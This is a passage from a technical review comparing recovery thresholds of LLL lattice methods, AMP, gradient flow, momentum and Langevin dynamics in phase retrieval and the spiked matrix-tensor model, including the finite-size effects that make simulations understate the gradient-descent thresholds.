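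Σᵢ εᵢ (λᵢ yᵢ) = 0.

The signal has dropped out of the equation. The numbers λᵢyᵢ are known, and only the N + 1 signs remain to be found.

Trying all the signs would take exponential time. Instead, the algorithm constructs a lattice in which every vector lists its whole-number coefficients kᵢ together with a hugely magnified copy of the sum Σ kᵢλᵢyᵢ. Such a vector is short only if the coefficients are small and the sum is almost exactly zero, which is the case for the true signs. If the numbers λᵢyᵢ have enough digits, every vector that is not a multiple of this one is so much longer that LLL cannot confuse them. With the signs in hand, the signal follows from a system of linear equations. (Song and colleagues treat a more general problem with cosines as labels, in which the algorithm also has to find other whole numbers.)

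If the signal's entries come from a known finite set, even less data is enough. *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Lattice Basis Reduction and Integer Relation* (2019) gives an LLL algorithm for this case, and Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021) report in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* that a single measurement suffices. This is possible only because a noiseless real number has infinitely many digits and can hold any amount of information.

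The method's dependence on digits is also its weakness. The guarantee of Song and colleagues allows an error in the labels of at most about exp(−(N log N)³), which is about 10⁻⁵³⁰⁰ for N = 10. Zadik and colleagues state that all existing LLL algorithms for statistical problems fail once the noise is as large as one over a power of N. The spectral method is far more robust. Mondelli and Montanari proved that at every α above its threshold, it tolerates some fixed amount of noise, however large N is.

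LLL is also slow. Song and colleagues quote an upper bound on its running time proportional to N⁶ times the cube of the number of digits. The method needs on the order of N³ digits, so the bound grows roughly as N¹⁵.

### What "hard" means after the exception

The conjecture has to be restricted to cases where the answer can still be found efficiently after a little independent noise is added to all the data. Zadik and colleagues show that restricting it to problems with some noise is not precise enough. In the clustering problem they study, the data points have Gaussian noise in every direction except a hidden one, along which each point's coordinate is exactly 1 or −1. Low-degree polynomials need on the order of N² points to solve this problem, while LLL needs N + 1.

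Yu and Zadik (2026), in *Stable Algorithms Lower Bounds for Estimation from MMSE Discontinuities*, explain some of the exceptions in terms of stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the data change slightly. Suppose a small amount of noise makes the lowest achievable error jump. A stable algorithm that was nearly optimal on clean data would give almost the same answer on noisy data and so beat the lowest achievable error there, which is impossible. Stable algorithms must therefore fail on the clean problem, even if an unstable one solves it. Yu and Zadik apply the argument to a problem that LLL solves, to random linear codes (where Gaussian elimination works, as it does for the XORSAT problem) and to finding a planted shortest path in a network, but not to phase retrieval.

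Phase retrieval with a little noise has also not been proved hard between α = 1 and 1.13. Song and colleagues proved that their cosine problem with small noise is hard, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. Their proof requires labels that oscillate rapidly with the projection, so it does not cover phase retrieval, where the label is the projection's absolute value.

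"Hard" in this interval therefore means that no known efficient algorithm succeeds if the labels contain even slight errors. This meaning is the relevant one for comparing optimisers because gradient descent, SGD, Langevin dynamics and AMP normally run in floating-point arithmetic with about 16 significant digits, where rounding alone introduces errors far larger than the LLL guarantee allows.

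## The spiked matrix-tensor model: gradient flow, momentum and Langevin dynamics

The calculated thresholds for gradient descent in phase retrieval depend on approximate statistics of the minima that the algorithm reaches. The spiked matrix-tensor model is a planted problem with a simpler random landscape, in which researchers can calculate both the minima of the loss and the path of the algorithm. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Marvels and pitfalls of the Langevin algorithm in noisy high-dimensional inference* to compare algorithms that follow the gradient with AMP.

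### One signal and two noisy observations

The signal w* is again a random vector on the sphere of radius √N. The algorithm receives two noisy records of it. One is a matrix built from products of two entries of the signal. The other is a tensor, a table with p indices instead of two, built from products of p entries. For p = 3, the case used below, the records are

Yᵢⱼ = w*ᵢ w*ⱼ / √N + noise of variance Δ₂,

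Tᵢⱼₖ = √2 w*ᵢ w*ⱼ w*ₖ / N + noise of variance Δ₃.

The problem size fixes the number of observations, so there is no α to vary, and the noise levels set the difficulty instead. With Δ₃ held fixed, the signal-to-noise ratio 1/Δ₂ plays the role of α, and each algorithm finds the signal when 1/Δ₂ is above that algorithm's threshold.

A single matrix entry contains almost no information. At N = 1,000, the signal contributes about 0.03 to an entry and the noise about 1. Urbani notes that the number of observations compensates for this, since the matrix has about 500,000 independent entries. Some uncertainty always remains, so even the best estimate has an overlap below 1. Success in this model therefore means weak recovery, although the overlap often jumps straight to a high value at the threshold.

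The loss adds up the squared differences between the observed entries and those that a candidate w would produce, with weights 1/(2Δ₂) for the matrix and 1/(2Δ₃) for the tensor. Apart from constants, it equals

L(w) = −N [m²/(2Δ₂) + m³/(3Δ₃)] + random Gaussian part.

The matrix alone would give an easy landscape whose only minima are an eigenvector and its negative. Adding the tensor makes the landscape rough. The tensor alone would be a poor benchmark because the known efficient algorithms work only if the noise shrinks as N grows, while the information-theoretic limit stays at a fixed noise level. Combining the two puts all the thresholds on the same scale.

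The tensor also adds almost nothing to the pull towards the signal at the start of a run. This pull is the slope of the bracket, m/Δ₂ + m²/Δ₃. With both noise levels at 1 and an overlap of 0.03, the matrix contributes 0.03 and the tensor 0.0009. But the random part of the tensor's contribution is at full strength from the beginning.

### Why theorists can solve this landscape

The random part of the loss is a Gaussian variable at every point of the sphere. Its covariance between two candidates depends only on their overlap q with each other and equals N Q(q), where

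Q(q) = q²/(2Δ₂) + q³/(3Δ₃).

Q also describes the pull of the signal. The gradient and the Hessian are derivatives of the loss, so they are Gaussian too, and Q determines their statistics.

At any stationary point with zero overlap, the Hessian is the sum of a symmetric Gaussian noise matrix, a spike in the direction of the signal and a multiple of the identity. The noise has strength σ, with σ² = 1/Δ₂ + 2/Δ₃, and the spike has strength −r, with r = 1/Δ₂. The multiple of the identity depends on the value of the loss and shifts all eigenvalues equally. Apart from this shift, the Hessian is the spiked matrix of the BBP transition with the sign of the spike reversed.

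In *Passed & Spurious*, Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues (2019) used this structure to count the minima with the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the average number of stationary points of a random function. At Δ₃ = 1, the spurious minima disappear when 1/Δ₂ reaches 2.57, the trivialisation threshold. The count is an average over data sets, but for minima with zero overlap, a separate calculation of the typical number gave the same or nearly the same result.

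### Dynamical mean-field theory

Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) reduces the N equations of motion to equations for a few functions of time, and these equations are particularly simple in this model.

One derivation starts by adding a single new entry to w. The other entries exert a force on it, and because this force is a sum of many small random terms, it acts like Gaussian noise. The new entry also disturbs the others slightly, and their response affects it at later times, which gives its motion a memory. The strength of the noise and of the memory depends on averages over the motion of the other entries. Because the new entry is statistically the same as the others, its own motion must reproduce these averages, and this condition determines them.

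Three functions are enough. The first is the overlap m(t) with the signal. The second is the two-time correlation C(t, s) = w(t) · w(s)/N, which measures how similar the candidate at time t is to the candidate at an earlier time s. The third is the response R(t, s), which measures how much a small push at time s changes the candidate at time t. For gradient flow, the overlap obeys

dm/dt = −μ(t) m(t) + Q′(m(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ R(t, s) Q″(C(t, s)) m(s) ds.

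The term with μ keeps w on the sphere, Q′(m) pulls it towards the signal, and the integral is a memory term that adds the effect of earlier states. The equations for C and R have the same ingredients.

These equations are closed, meaning that their only unknowns are m, C, R and μ, and the condition C(t, t) = 1 determines μ. A computer can therefore solve them forwards from time zero without generating any data or simulating any vector. Sarao Mannelli and Zdeborová (2020) explain in *Thresholds of descending algorithms in inference problems* that the equations for most models do not close in this way, so one has to guess the functions and correct them repeatedly until they are consistent, which limits how far in time the calculation can go.

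The derivation is not mathematically rigorous. Ben Arous, Dembo and Guionnet proved the equations in 2006 for a closely related model without a signal, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues expected in *Passed & Spurious* that the proof would extend to the planted version. In *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* (2019), Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues simulated gradient flow at N = 65,535 and found very good agreement with the equations.

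### Gradient flow succeeds despite the spurious minima

Gradient flow starts to reach the minimum near the signal while the landscape still contains exponentially many spurious minima. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found this by solving the DMFT equations from an initial overlap of 10⁻¹⁰ and measuring how long the overlap took to reach half its final value. They fitted a power law to find where this time diverges. At Δ₃ = 1, it diverges at 1/Δ₂ = 1.97, well below the trivialisation threshold of 2.57, where the spurious minima disappear. At Δ₃ = 4, the two values are 1.35 and 1.57.

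They also found that gradient flow can be very slow even above the trivialisation threshold, where no spurious minima are left. Since gradient flow can also succeed when spurious minima exist, counting minima is a poor guide to its performance.

The explanation in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* starts from the shift in the Hessian, which depends on the value of the loss. At high loss, the shift is small and many eigenvalues are negative, so the stationary points are saddles with a number of downhill directions proportional to N. At low loss, the shift is large enough to make the whole bulk of the spectrum positive. The threshold states lie at the loss in between, where the lower edge of the bulk is exactly zero. They are the most numerous and the flattest minima, so they are the natural candidates for trapping a descent from a random start.

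At first, the overlap is so small that gradient flow behaves as if there were no signal. The loss falls quickly, then more and more slowly, and approaches that of the threshold states. The flow never quite stops, because the threshold states have nearly flat directions along which it keeps drifting. Physicists call this aging, because the motion slows as the run gets longer.

What happens next depends on the spike. If r is below the BBP transition at σ, gradient flow stays near the threshold states with zero overlap. If r is above σ, one eigenvalue leaves the bulk and becomes negative, with the value

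2σ − r − σ²/r = −(r − σ)²/r.

Gradient flow then leaves the threshold states along the corresponding eigenvector, gains overlap and descends to the minimum near the signal.

The spurious minima below the threshold states can survive this change. The bulk of their Hessian spectrum starts above zero, so the outlying eigenvalue is still positive when it separates from the bulk and becomes negative only at a larger r. The landscape trivialises only when the last of these minima becomes unstable. They could trap gradient flow if it came close to them, but at large N a random start practically never leads there.

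### The gradient-flow threshold

Gradient flow succeeds when r exceeds σ. For a tensor with p indices, σ² is 1/Δ₂ + (p − 1)/Δₚ, so the threshold is where

1/Δ₂ = √(1/Δ₂ + (p − 1)/Δₚ).

Squaring both sides and solving the quadratic equation gives

1/Δ₂ = ½ [1 + √(1 + 4(p − 1)/Δₚ)].

For p = 3 and Δ₃ = 1, the square root is 3 and the threshold is 1/Δ₂ = 2, compared with 1.97 from the fit to the DMFT times. For Δ₃ = 4, the formula gives 1.37 and the fit gives 1.35. As Δ₃ tends to infinity, the tensor becomes irrelevant and the threshold falls to 1, the BBP transition of the matrix alone.

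Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also derived the formula from the DMFT equations without using the Hessian. When gradient flow ages near the threshold states, the response consists of a fast part, whose integral over time is 1/σ, and a slow part that has a negligible effect on a small overlap. The function μ settles at 2σ. Inserting these values into the equation for the overlap gives

dm/dt = (−2σ + r + σ² · 1/σ) m = (r − σ) m.

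The overlap grows if r is greater than σ, which is the same condition as before. (This calculation treats the growth as infinitely slow, so it locates the threshold but does not give the speed.)

Loss curves at Δ₃ = 1 for four signal-to-noise ratios provide a further check. At ratios of 1.5 and 1.9, the loss settled at the value calculated for the threshold states. At 2.3 and 2.7, it stayed near that value for a while and then dropped to the loss of the minimum near the signal.

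Runs near the threshold take so long because the negative eigenvalue is small there. At 1/Δ₂ = 2.3 it is −0.022, so an overlap growing at this rate needs about 1,000 units of time to increase from 10⁻¹⁰ to order 1. At 2.7 the eigenvalue is −0.105, and the same growth takes about 220 units. Because the eigenvalue depends on the square of r − σ, halving the distance to the threshold makes the escape take roughly four times as long.

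The threshold formula was described in 2019 as a conjecture from a mathematical point of view. But the agreement between two derivations and the numerical solutions makes it much more secure than the corresponding values for phase retrieval.

### Momentum changes the speed but not the threshold

Practitioners rarely use plain gradient descent. Most add momentum, which lets each step build on earlier ones. Polyak's heavy-ball method keeps a velocity v and updates

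v ← βv + ∇L(w), w ← w − ηv,

where η is the step size and β, between 0 and 1, sets how long the velocity persists. Nesterov acceleration first moves the candidate further along its previous step and computes the gradient there. For many convex losses, such methods have the best possible worst-case speed among algorithms that use only gradients. Much less is known about other losses. *Continuized Nesterov Acceleration for Non-Convex Optimization* (2025) cites classes of non-convex functions on which plain gradient descent already has the best worst-case guarantee, and describes the benefit of momentum there as an active research question.

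Momentum could plausibly also lower the recovery threshold, because it can carry the dynamics through shallow minima that would stop gradient flow, and the threshold states are very shallow. Sarao Mannelli and Urbani (2021), in *Analytical Study of Momentum-Based Acceleration Methods in Paradigmatic High-Dimensional Non-Convex Problems*, tested this by deriving DMFT equations for heavy-ball momentum and Nesterov acceleration. These equations involve more functions than those for gradient flow because each method tracks two vectors, and the correlations between them must be included. Without a signal, the solutions agreed well with simulations at N = 1,024. With a signal, finite-size effects were stronger, and the simulations used N = 8,192.

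They then measured how long each method took to reach 90 percent of the best overlap available to it and extrapolated to the point where this time diverges. For p = 3 and several values of Δ₃, heavy ball, Nesterov acceleration and gradient descent had the same threshold to within the accuracy of the calculation, although both momentum methods were faster than gradient descent. The heavy-ball thresholds are for a single setting, β = 0.9 and η = 0.01, and every threshold was estimated from a fit, so a small difference could have gone undetected.

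The mechanism described above suggests why the thresholds agree. Suppose that a momentum method also approaches the threshold states. Near one of them, a small displacement along an eigenvector of the Hessian grows only if the eigenvalue is negative, whatever the value of β. Momentum only makes the growth faster. With β = 0.9, a steady gradient builds up a velocity ten times as large as the gradient, so a slow escape takes about a tenth of the steps.

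### Langevin dynamics

Thermal noise does change the threshold. If Langevin dynamics in this model runs for long enough at temperature T = 1, it visits each candidate with the probability that Bayesian statistics assigns to it given the data. The average over these visits is the estimate with the smallest possible mean squared error. However, the time required can be exponential in N.

At a positive temperature, the algorithm does not come to rest at a point. It wanders around within a region, and two candidates from the same region have an overlap q below 1 with each other. This wandering partly averages out the roughness of the tensor. In the stability calculation, the tensor's contribution to σ² falls from 2/Δ₃ to 2q/Δ₃, with q = 1 − TΔ₂ at the threshold. (The relevant matrix is now the Hessian of a free energy, which takes the wandering into account.) Sarao Mannelli and Zdeborová give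 the resulting condition for any temperature up to 1. The overlap grows if

1/Δ₂ > √(1/Δ₂ + 2(1 − TΔ₂)/Δ₃).

At T = 0 this is the condition for gradient flow. At T = 1 it simplifies to 1/Δ₂ > √(2/Δ₃), and 1/Δ₂ must also exceed 1. For Δ₃ = 1, the threshold on 1/Δ₂ falls from 2 at T = 0 to 1.80 at T = 0.5 and 1.41 at T = 1.

The numerical evidence supports the value at T = 1. In *Marvels and pitfalls*, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues solved the DMFT equations at Δ₃ = 1 and fitted a divergence at Δ₂ = 0.72, or 1/Δ₂ = 1.39. The fitted exponent was 2.24, not far from the 2 suggested by the square in the eigenvalue formula. They had to start from an overlap of 10⁻⁴⁰, the overlap of a random start at N = 10⁸⁰. Larger initial overlaps made the algorithm look better than it is, and the estimates approached the formula only as the initial overlap decreased. A simulation with a few thousand unknowns would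 therefore probably show Langevin dynamics succeeding below its true threshold.

Surprisingly, making the tensor more accurate by reducing Δ₃ makes the signal harder for Langevin dynamics to find, although it makes the problem easier for AMP. At Δ₂ = 0.7, the time Langevin dynamics took to find the signal rose steeply as Δ₃ decreased, and the formula puts the point of failure at Δ₃ = 0.98. A more accurate tensor has more weight in the loss, which makes the landscape rougher at the start, when the tensor does not yet help to find the signal.

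The same researchers also used the replica method to calculate where the glassy states that could trap the algorithm disappear. This calculation confirmed that such states exist in part of the region where AMP works, but the boundary did not match the one from the DMFT equations, and the mismatch remains unexplained.

### Comparison with AMP

AMP comes in two versions for this model, and it matters which one is compared with which algorithm. Bayes-optimal AMP aims at the same average as Langevin dynamics at T = 1. If m is its overlap before normalisation, one iteration changes it to

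1 − 1/(1 + m/Δ₂ + m²/Δ₃).

For small m this is m/Δ₂, so the overlap grows if 1/Δ₂ is greater than 1, whatever the tensor noise. The estimate starts as a very short vector, and the tensor enters through products of two of the estimate's entries, so both the tensor's signal and its noise are negligible in the first iterations. If Δ₃ is at least 1, the threshold 1/Δ₂ = 1 is also the information limit. For smaller Δ₃, the data determine the signal even at somewhat lower values of 1/Δ₂, so this model has a hard phase too.

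Like gradient flow, maximum-likelihood AMP searches for the minimum of the loss. It keeps its estimate at full length, so the tensor noise affects it from the start. When the overlap m is small, each iteration multiplies it by (1/Δ₂)/√(1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃), and setting this factor to 1 gives the threshold. The threshold condition is the same as for gradient flow, except that 1/Δ₃ replaces 2/Δ₃.

| | Threshold in 1/Δ₂ at Δ₃ = 1 | Threshold in 1/Δ₂ at Δ₃ = 4 |
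|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal AMP | 1 | 1 |
| Langevin dynamics, T = 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Maximum-likelihood AMP | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Gradient flow | 2 | 1.37 |
| Trivialisation of the landscape | 2.57 | 1.57 |

At Δ₃ = 1, gradient flow needs twice the signal-to-noise ratio of Bayes-optimal AMP. Part of this gap comes from minimising the loss instead of computing the Bayesian average, which raises AMP's threshold from 1 to 1.62. The remaining gap, from 1.62 to 2, is between two algorithms that both minimise the loss. Where both succeed, they find the same minimum and reach the same overlap, about 0.78 at 1/Δ₂ = 2.

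The differences between the algorithms shrink as the tensor gets noisier. Langevin dynamics at T = 1 matches Bayes-optimal AMP for every Δ₃ above 2. The ranking in the table therefore applies to a rough landscape, and the size of the gaps depends on how much of the loss comes from the tensor.

### Annealing the tensor

Ordinary annealing starts at a high temperature and cools slowly, which is equivalent to starting with a high noise level for both the matrix and the tensor and reducing the two together. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues argue that this would not get Langevin dynamics past its threshold. They found a schedule that does, which keeps the matrix at its correct weight and starts the tensor with almost no weight.

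In their calculations, the algorithm's assumed tensor noise started at about 100 and fell exponentially towards the true value, Δ₃. At first the landscape is nearly that of the matrix alone, and the overlap grows whenever Δ₂ is below 1. By the time the tensor has a significant effect, the overlap is large enough that the tensor also drives the estimate towards the signal. The schedule has to be slow enough for the overlap to grow in the first stage, which takes on the order of 100 units of time at Δ₂ = 0.7. At Δ₂ = 0.9 it would take more than 1,000, and all the schedules they tried were too fast. With enough time, the method should in principle work wherever AMP does.

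This result is strange from a Bayesian point of view, because the true noise levels are known and yet the Langevin algorithm does better when one of them is set to a wrong value. For AMP, wrong parameters provably never help. The paper leaves open the underlying reason why AMP avoids the difficulties of Langevin dynamics.

Gradient flow on the matrix part of the loss alone would succeed from 1/Δ₂ = 1, so its threshold of 1/Δ₂ = 2 on the full loss at Δ₃ = 1 depends on giving the tensor its full statistical weight from the first step. Giving the tensor less weight at the start is a remedy specific to this model, because the loss separates into an easy matrix part and a rough tensor part. In phase retrieval, every measurement contributes to both the signal and the roughness, so the loss cannot be separated this way.

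## Gradient descent from a random start in phase retrieval

Gradient descent for phase retrieval uses the full loss from the first step. From a random start, it can reach the signal only if the loss surface slopes towards the signal somewhere along its path. In 2020, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues made the first estimate of how much data this requires, for the quartic loss.

### The plateau and the escape from it

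Sarao Mannelli and colleagues ran gradient descent with N = 16,384 unknowns at α = 6, 12, 18 and 24. In all cases the loss fell quickly at first and then approached a plateau. At α = 6 it never fell to zero. At α = 12 the runs spent a long time near the plateau, and only some of them found the signal. At α = 18 and 24 the loss soon dropped to zero as the algorithm found the signal.

To identify the plateau, they repeated the runs with random labels that had the same spread as the real ones. These data contain no signal, so the loss can only settle in spurious minima. After a very long time, it settled at a value that matched the plateau in the runs with real labels. They took this value as the loss of the threshold states.

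The control works because, on the equator, the loss surface has the same statistics with real labels as with random ones. If a candidate w is perpendicular to the signal, its projections depend only on the parts of the measurement vectors perpendicular to the signal, while the labels depend only on the parts along it. For Gaussian vectors these parts are independent. The sign symmetry of phase retrieval also matters, because it makes the early part of the run uninformative. In most learning problems a simple linear regression already beats a random guess, so gradient descent would not stay at zero overlap for long.

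Sarao Mannelli and colleagues then tracked the eigenvalues of the Hessian during a run with N = 2,048 and α = 10. For about 1,200 steps, the lower part of the spectrum moved as a single bulk. When the loss reached the level of the threshold states, the smallest eigenvalue separated from the bulk and became more and more negative, and gradient descent followed its eigenvector to the signal.

They repeated the measurement for N between 512 and 8,192, examining the Hessian when the loss reached the plateau value. Above a certain α, the gap between the two smallest eigenvalues began to grow, while the gap between the second and third stayed small. The first eigenvector began to overlap with the signal at about the same α, where the overlap also varied most between runs. All three are signs of a BBP transition, but the α at which they appeared increased with N, so these simulations do not directly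 give the threshold at infinite N.

### From the plateau to a threshold of 13.8

The threshold can be calculated from the Hessian. Each measurement contributes a matrix f xᵢxᵢᵀ/N, where f is the second derivative of that measurement's term in the loss. For a number λ below the bulk, let −s be the average of 1/(λ − λⱼ) over the eigenvalues λⱼ of the bulk. At large N, random matrix theory relates the two by

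λ = −1/s + α E[f/(1 + s f)],

where E is an average over the measurements. An outlier associated with the signal has to satisfy a different equation,

λ = α E[f y²/(1 + s f)].

(The constraint that keeps w on the sphere shifts all eigenvalues equally and does not affect the comparison.) The lower edge of the bulk is the highest λ that the first expression reaches as s increases from zero, so its derivative is zero there. At the BBP transition the outlier sits exactly at this edge. Writing κ for s f/(1 + s f), these two requirements become

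α E[κ²] = 1 and α E[(1 − y²) κ] = 1.

The only input is the joint distribution of the projections h and the labels y. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues had to approximate this distribution at the threshold states, because gradient descent has already adjusted the projections to the labels by then.

They made two assumptions to do so. One was that these states are marginal, meaning that the lower edge of the bulk of the Hessian's spectrum is exactly zero. The replica calculation has a parameter that sets the loss of the minima under study. Normally one chooses it to find the lowest loss, but they chose it to satisfy the marginality condition.

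They also assumed that the candidates form one level of clusters. Any two candidates in the same cluster have the same fixed overlap, and any two in different clusters have another, which is zero here. The "one step" in the one-step replica method refers to this single level of clusters. More accurate versions allow clusters within clusters.

The approximation agreed reasonably well with 1,000 simulations on shuffled labels at N = 2,048. The approximate loss of the threshold states differed only slightly from the simulated value, and the first four moments of the projections agreed well. Inserting the approximate distribution into the conditions above gave α = 13.8.

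This number is finite, which was a result in itself. Earlier proofs guaranteed that the spurious minima disappear only when the number of measurements per unknown grows like (log N)³, which is about 900 at N = 16,384, before multiplying by any constant. The calculation suggested that the logarithmic factors are unnecessary.

The predicted threshold of 13.8 does not fit the success rates at N up to 8,192, which were already high at α ≈ 7. Those high rates are also hard to reconcile with the mixed results at α = 12, and a doubling of N is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Some of the runs at α = 12 may have needed more time. The replica approximation is also unlikely to explain the gap between 7 and 13.8, since it changes the threshold by only about 5 percent for the normalised loss described below.

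### A direction that exists at first and then disappears

Bonnaire and colleagues found an explanation by following the Hessian from the very beginning of the descent. They used the normalised loss

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (hᵢ² − yᵢ²)² / (a + yᵢ²),

mostly with a = 1. Each measurement then contributes to the Hessian with the weight

f = 2(3h² − y²)/(a + y²),

which never falls below −2.

At a random start, h and y are independent Gaussian projections (y up to its sign), and the two conditions give a threshold of α = 1.13 for a = 1. Above this threshold, the Hessian at almost any random point has an isolated lowest eigenvalue whose eigenvector points partly towards the signal, while below it there is no such direction.

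The value 1.13 matches AMP's threshold for exact recovery only by coincidence. AMP's threshold comes from the recursion for its signal strength and doesn't depend on the loss that gradient descent uses. The Hessian's threshold changes with a. For a = 0.1 it is 2.16, while AMP's threshold remains 1.13. Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, calculated the dependence in more detail and found that the Hessian's threshold is lowest at an intermediate value of a. That value is the boundary between two kinds of BBP transition, one in which the eigenvector's overlap with the signal grows continuously from zero and one in which it jumps.

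Gradient descent can fail to reach the signal even when the Hessian at the starting point has a direction towards it. For a = 1, the Hessian at the threshold states develops such a direction only at α = 6.55, or 6.9 according to the one-step replica calculation. At smaller α, the descent can therefore start where the curvature is informative and move to a region where it is not.

This can happen because the weights change during the descent. For example, a measurement with the large label y = 2 and a small initial projection h = 0.5 starts with a weight of −1.3. Measurement vectors with large labels tend to lie along the signal, so this measurement helps to create the downhill direction. During the descent, the algorithm can reduce the loss by increasing h towards 2, even if the overlap with the signal stays at zero. At h = 2 the weight is +3.2, and the measurement curves the loss upwards.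 Maillard and colleagues confirmed that the projections adjust in this way. At the minima they studied on the equator, projections and labels were closely aligned despite the zero overlap.

For infinite N and a = 1, this gives three regimes:

- Below α = 1.13, the Hessian at the start has no direction correlated with the signal. Gradient descent ends in the threshold states.
- Between 1.13 and 6.55, the direction exists at the start but disappears into the bulk after a finite time. Gradient descent again ends in the threshold states.
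- Above 6.55, the threshold states are saddles with one negative direction, which leads towards the signal. Gradient descent reaches them first and then escapes.

The time at which the useful direction disappears grows with α, from zero at α = 1.13 to infinity at α = 6.55. Even at α ≈ 5.05, fairly close to the threshold, it disappears after 3 units of time. Bonnaire and colleagues used a step size of 0.006 in their simulations and allowed 99,000 steps at N = 2,048, so the direction is available for only about the first 500 steps, or 0.5% of the run.

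### Why simulations understate the threshold

While the informative direction exists, the overlap grows from its initial size of about 1/√N roughly as

m(t) ≈ exp(ct)/√N,

where the constant c depends on the curvature at the start. The overlap becomes of order 1 when exp(ct) is about √N, which happens at

t ≈ log N / (2c),

with the natural logarithm. For N = 1,000 this is 3.5/c, and for N = 1,000,000 it is 6.9/c. A problem with a thousand times as many unknowns needs only twice as much time to escape from the equator.

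The outcome depends on whether the overlap becomes large before the direction disappears. The lifetime of the direction depends on α and not on N, whereas the escape time grows without limit as N increases. At infinite N, the escape therefore comes too late unless α is above 6.55. At the sizes people simulate, log N is small, so the overlap can become large before the direction disappears.

Suppose, for illustration, that the overlap grows a hundredfold before the direction disappears, and that a run succeeds if the overlap has reached 0.5 by then. A run must then start with an overlap of at least 0.005 in absolute value. About 87 percent of random starts do so at N = 1,000, 11 percent at N = 100,000, and fewer than one in a million at N = 1,000,000. An experimenter working at N = 1,000 would conclude that gradient descent usually succeeds at this α, although it always fails at infinite N.

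A small increase in α can make up for a large increase in N. If N becomes a hundred times larger, the overlap has to grow by a further factor of ten, which takes only 2.3/c more units of time. A slightly higher α provides this time because the direction lasts longer. The apparent threshold therefore rises with log N, too slowly for the usual comparison of two or three sizes to show where it will end.

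In one successful run at N = 2,048 and α = 3.1, the loss fell quickly and then stayed on a plateau for most of the run, as it would for a trapped algorithm. But the overlap had grown to about 0.4 in absolute value by the start of the plateau. That far from the equator, the Hessian still had a negative direction towards the signal's mirror image, and the run eventually reached it. The run avoided the minima on the equator, which were still stable at α = 3.1. In another run, at N = 256 and α = 2, the Hessian started with this negative direction but lost it during the run, which finished in a bad minimum.

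Bonnaire and colleagues also measured how fast the apparent threshold rises with N, by finding the α at which 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of random starts succeed for five sizes from N = 256 to N = 8,192. These values increased with log N and all lay between roughly 2.4 and 3.4. Since N doubled five times, each doubling added at most about 0.2. At that rate, the apparent threshold would reach 6.55 only after about 16 more doublings, at N of about 500 million. The required N is probably larger, because the lifetime of the direction increases more steeply with α near 6.55, so the threshold should rise more slowly there.

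*The role of the time-dependent Hessian in high-dimensional optimization* (Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota, 2025), the journal version of this work, stresses that early negative curvature lets gradient descent recover signals of realistic size with much less data than the infinite-N theory requires. The apparent threshold near 3 is the relevant number for a problem with N = 10,000 unknowns, but it is misleading when comparing algorithms at infinite N.

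The same mechanism probably explains why Sarao Mannelli and colleagues saw success at half their predicted α. Bonnaire and colleagues say so, but they demonstrated the mechanism only for the normalised loss. The calculation at the start depends on a sharp lower edge that the quartic loss does not have, so nobody has derived a counterpart to the value of 1.13 for that loss.

An algorithm can succeed despite a waiting time proportional to log N. AMP has this waiting time in the proof of Chen and colleagues and still reaches its thresholds, because its growth factor stays constant while the overlap is small. Gradient descent loses its growth rate during the wait because it fits the labels in directions unrelated to the signal.

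### Starts held at the equator

The drift with log N makes it impossible to test the value 6.55 with ordinary random starts. Bonnaire and colleagues removed the early advantage by first holding runs at zero overlap with the signal. After every constrained step, they subtracted the component of w along the signal. By the time they released the constraint, the informative direction of the initial Hessian no longer had any influence.

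The gradient at the final constrained point still has a small component towards the signal, about √N times smaller than the gradient's norm. If the state is unstable in that direction, releasing the constraint is enough to start an escape, and the overlap begins to grow.

For a = 1 and N = 512, 1,024 and 2,048, these runs gave a transition at α ≈ 5.5, about 16 percent below the calculated 6.55. The transition is still far above the values for ordinary random starts, which supports the claim that runs from ordinary random starts succeed because of what happens early on.

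Several simple explanations for the remaining gap do not work. With a step size ten times smaller, the transition was at about 5.65, the same within the uncertainty. At N = 512, holding the overlap at zero for anywhere from 30,000 to 120,000 steps made no difference. Stopping the runs too soon after the release would turn some successes into failures, which would raise the measured threshold instead of lowering it.

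The choice of minima is also unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Bonnaire and colleagues obtained 6.55 by collecting the projections and labels from constrained runs of the same kind and inserting them into the conditions for the BBP transition, so the calculation and the experiment use the same states. To check the numerical procedure, they applied it to random starts and accurately recovered 1.13. For the threshold states, they combined results from three sizes, and several hundred simulations at N = 8,192 gave the same 6.55.

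Bonnaire and colleagues leave open how an unstable direction at infinite N leads to an actual escape at N = 2,048, though they suspect further strong finite-size effects. The BBP transition is gradual at finite N, so a few of the lowest eigenvectors may already have some overlap with the signal below 6.55. These directions are almost flat in a marginal state, and a small push may be enough for an escape. But this effect should also shift the curves as N grows, and the three sizes show no clear shift. Larger constrained simulations would help to settle this.

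The gap is much smaller for a = 0.1, where the curves cross at about 4.5 and the calculation gives 4.65. Maillard and colleagues also report very good agreement for a = 0.01.

| Loss | Initial Hessian becomes informative | Threshold states become unstable | Measured with constrained starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartic | not calculated | 13.8 (replica) | not measured |
| Normalised, a = 1 | 1.13 | 6.55 (6.9 by replica) | about 5.5 |
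| Normalised, a = 0.1 | 2.16 | 4.65 | about 4.5 |

Reducing a from 1 to 0.1 makes the start less informative but the threshold states easier to leave. In the simulations, ordinary random starts did better with a = 0.1, although they should have done worse if the early direction were all that mattered at finite N. The α at which the direction first appears is therefore a poor guide to which loss works best. How quickly the overlap grows and how long the direction lasts must also matter, and both can change with the loss.

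### Starts along the informative direction

To start gradient descent in the informative direction, Bonnaire and colleagues computed the Hessian at a random point and used the eigenvector of its smallest eigenvalue as the starting point. Above α = 1.13, this vector's overlap with the signal does not shrink as N grows, so gradient descent avoids the escape time of order log N.

This spectral start has a recovery threshold of 2.14, about a third of the calculated threshold for random starts. Between 1.13 and 2.14, minima away from the equator evidently still trap the descent, although they are closer to the signal than the threshold states are.

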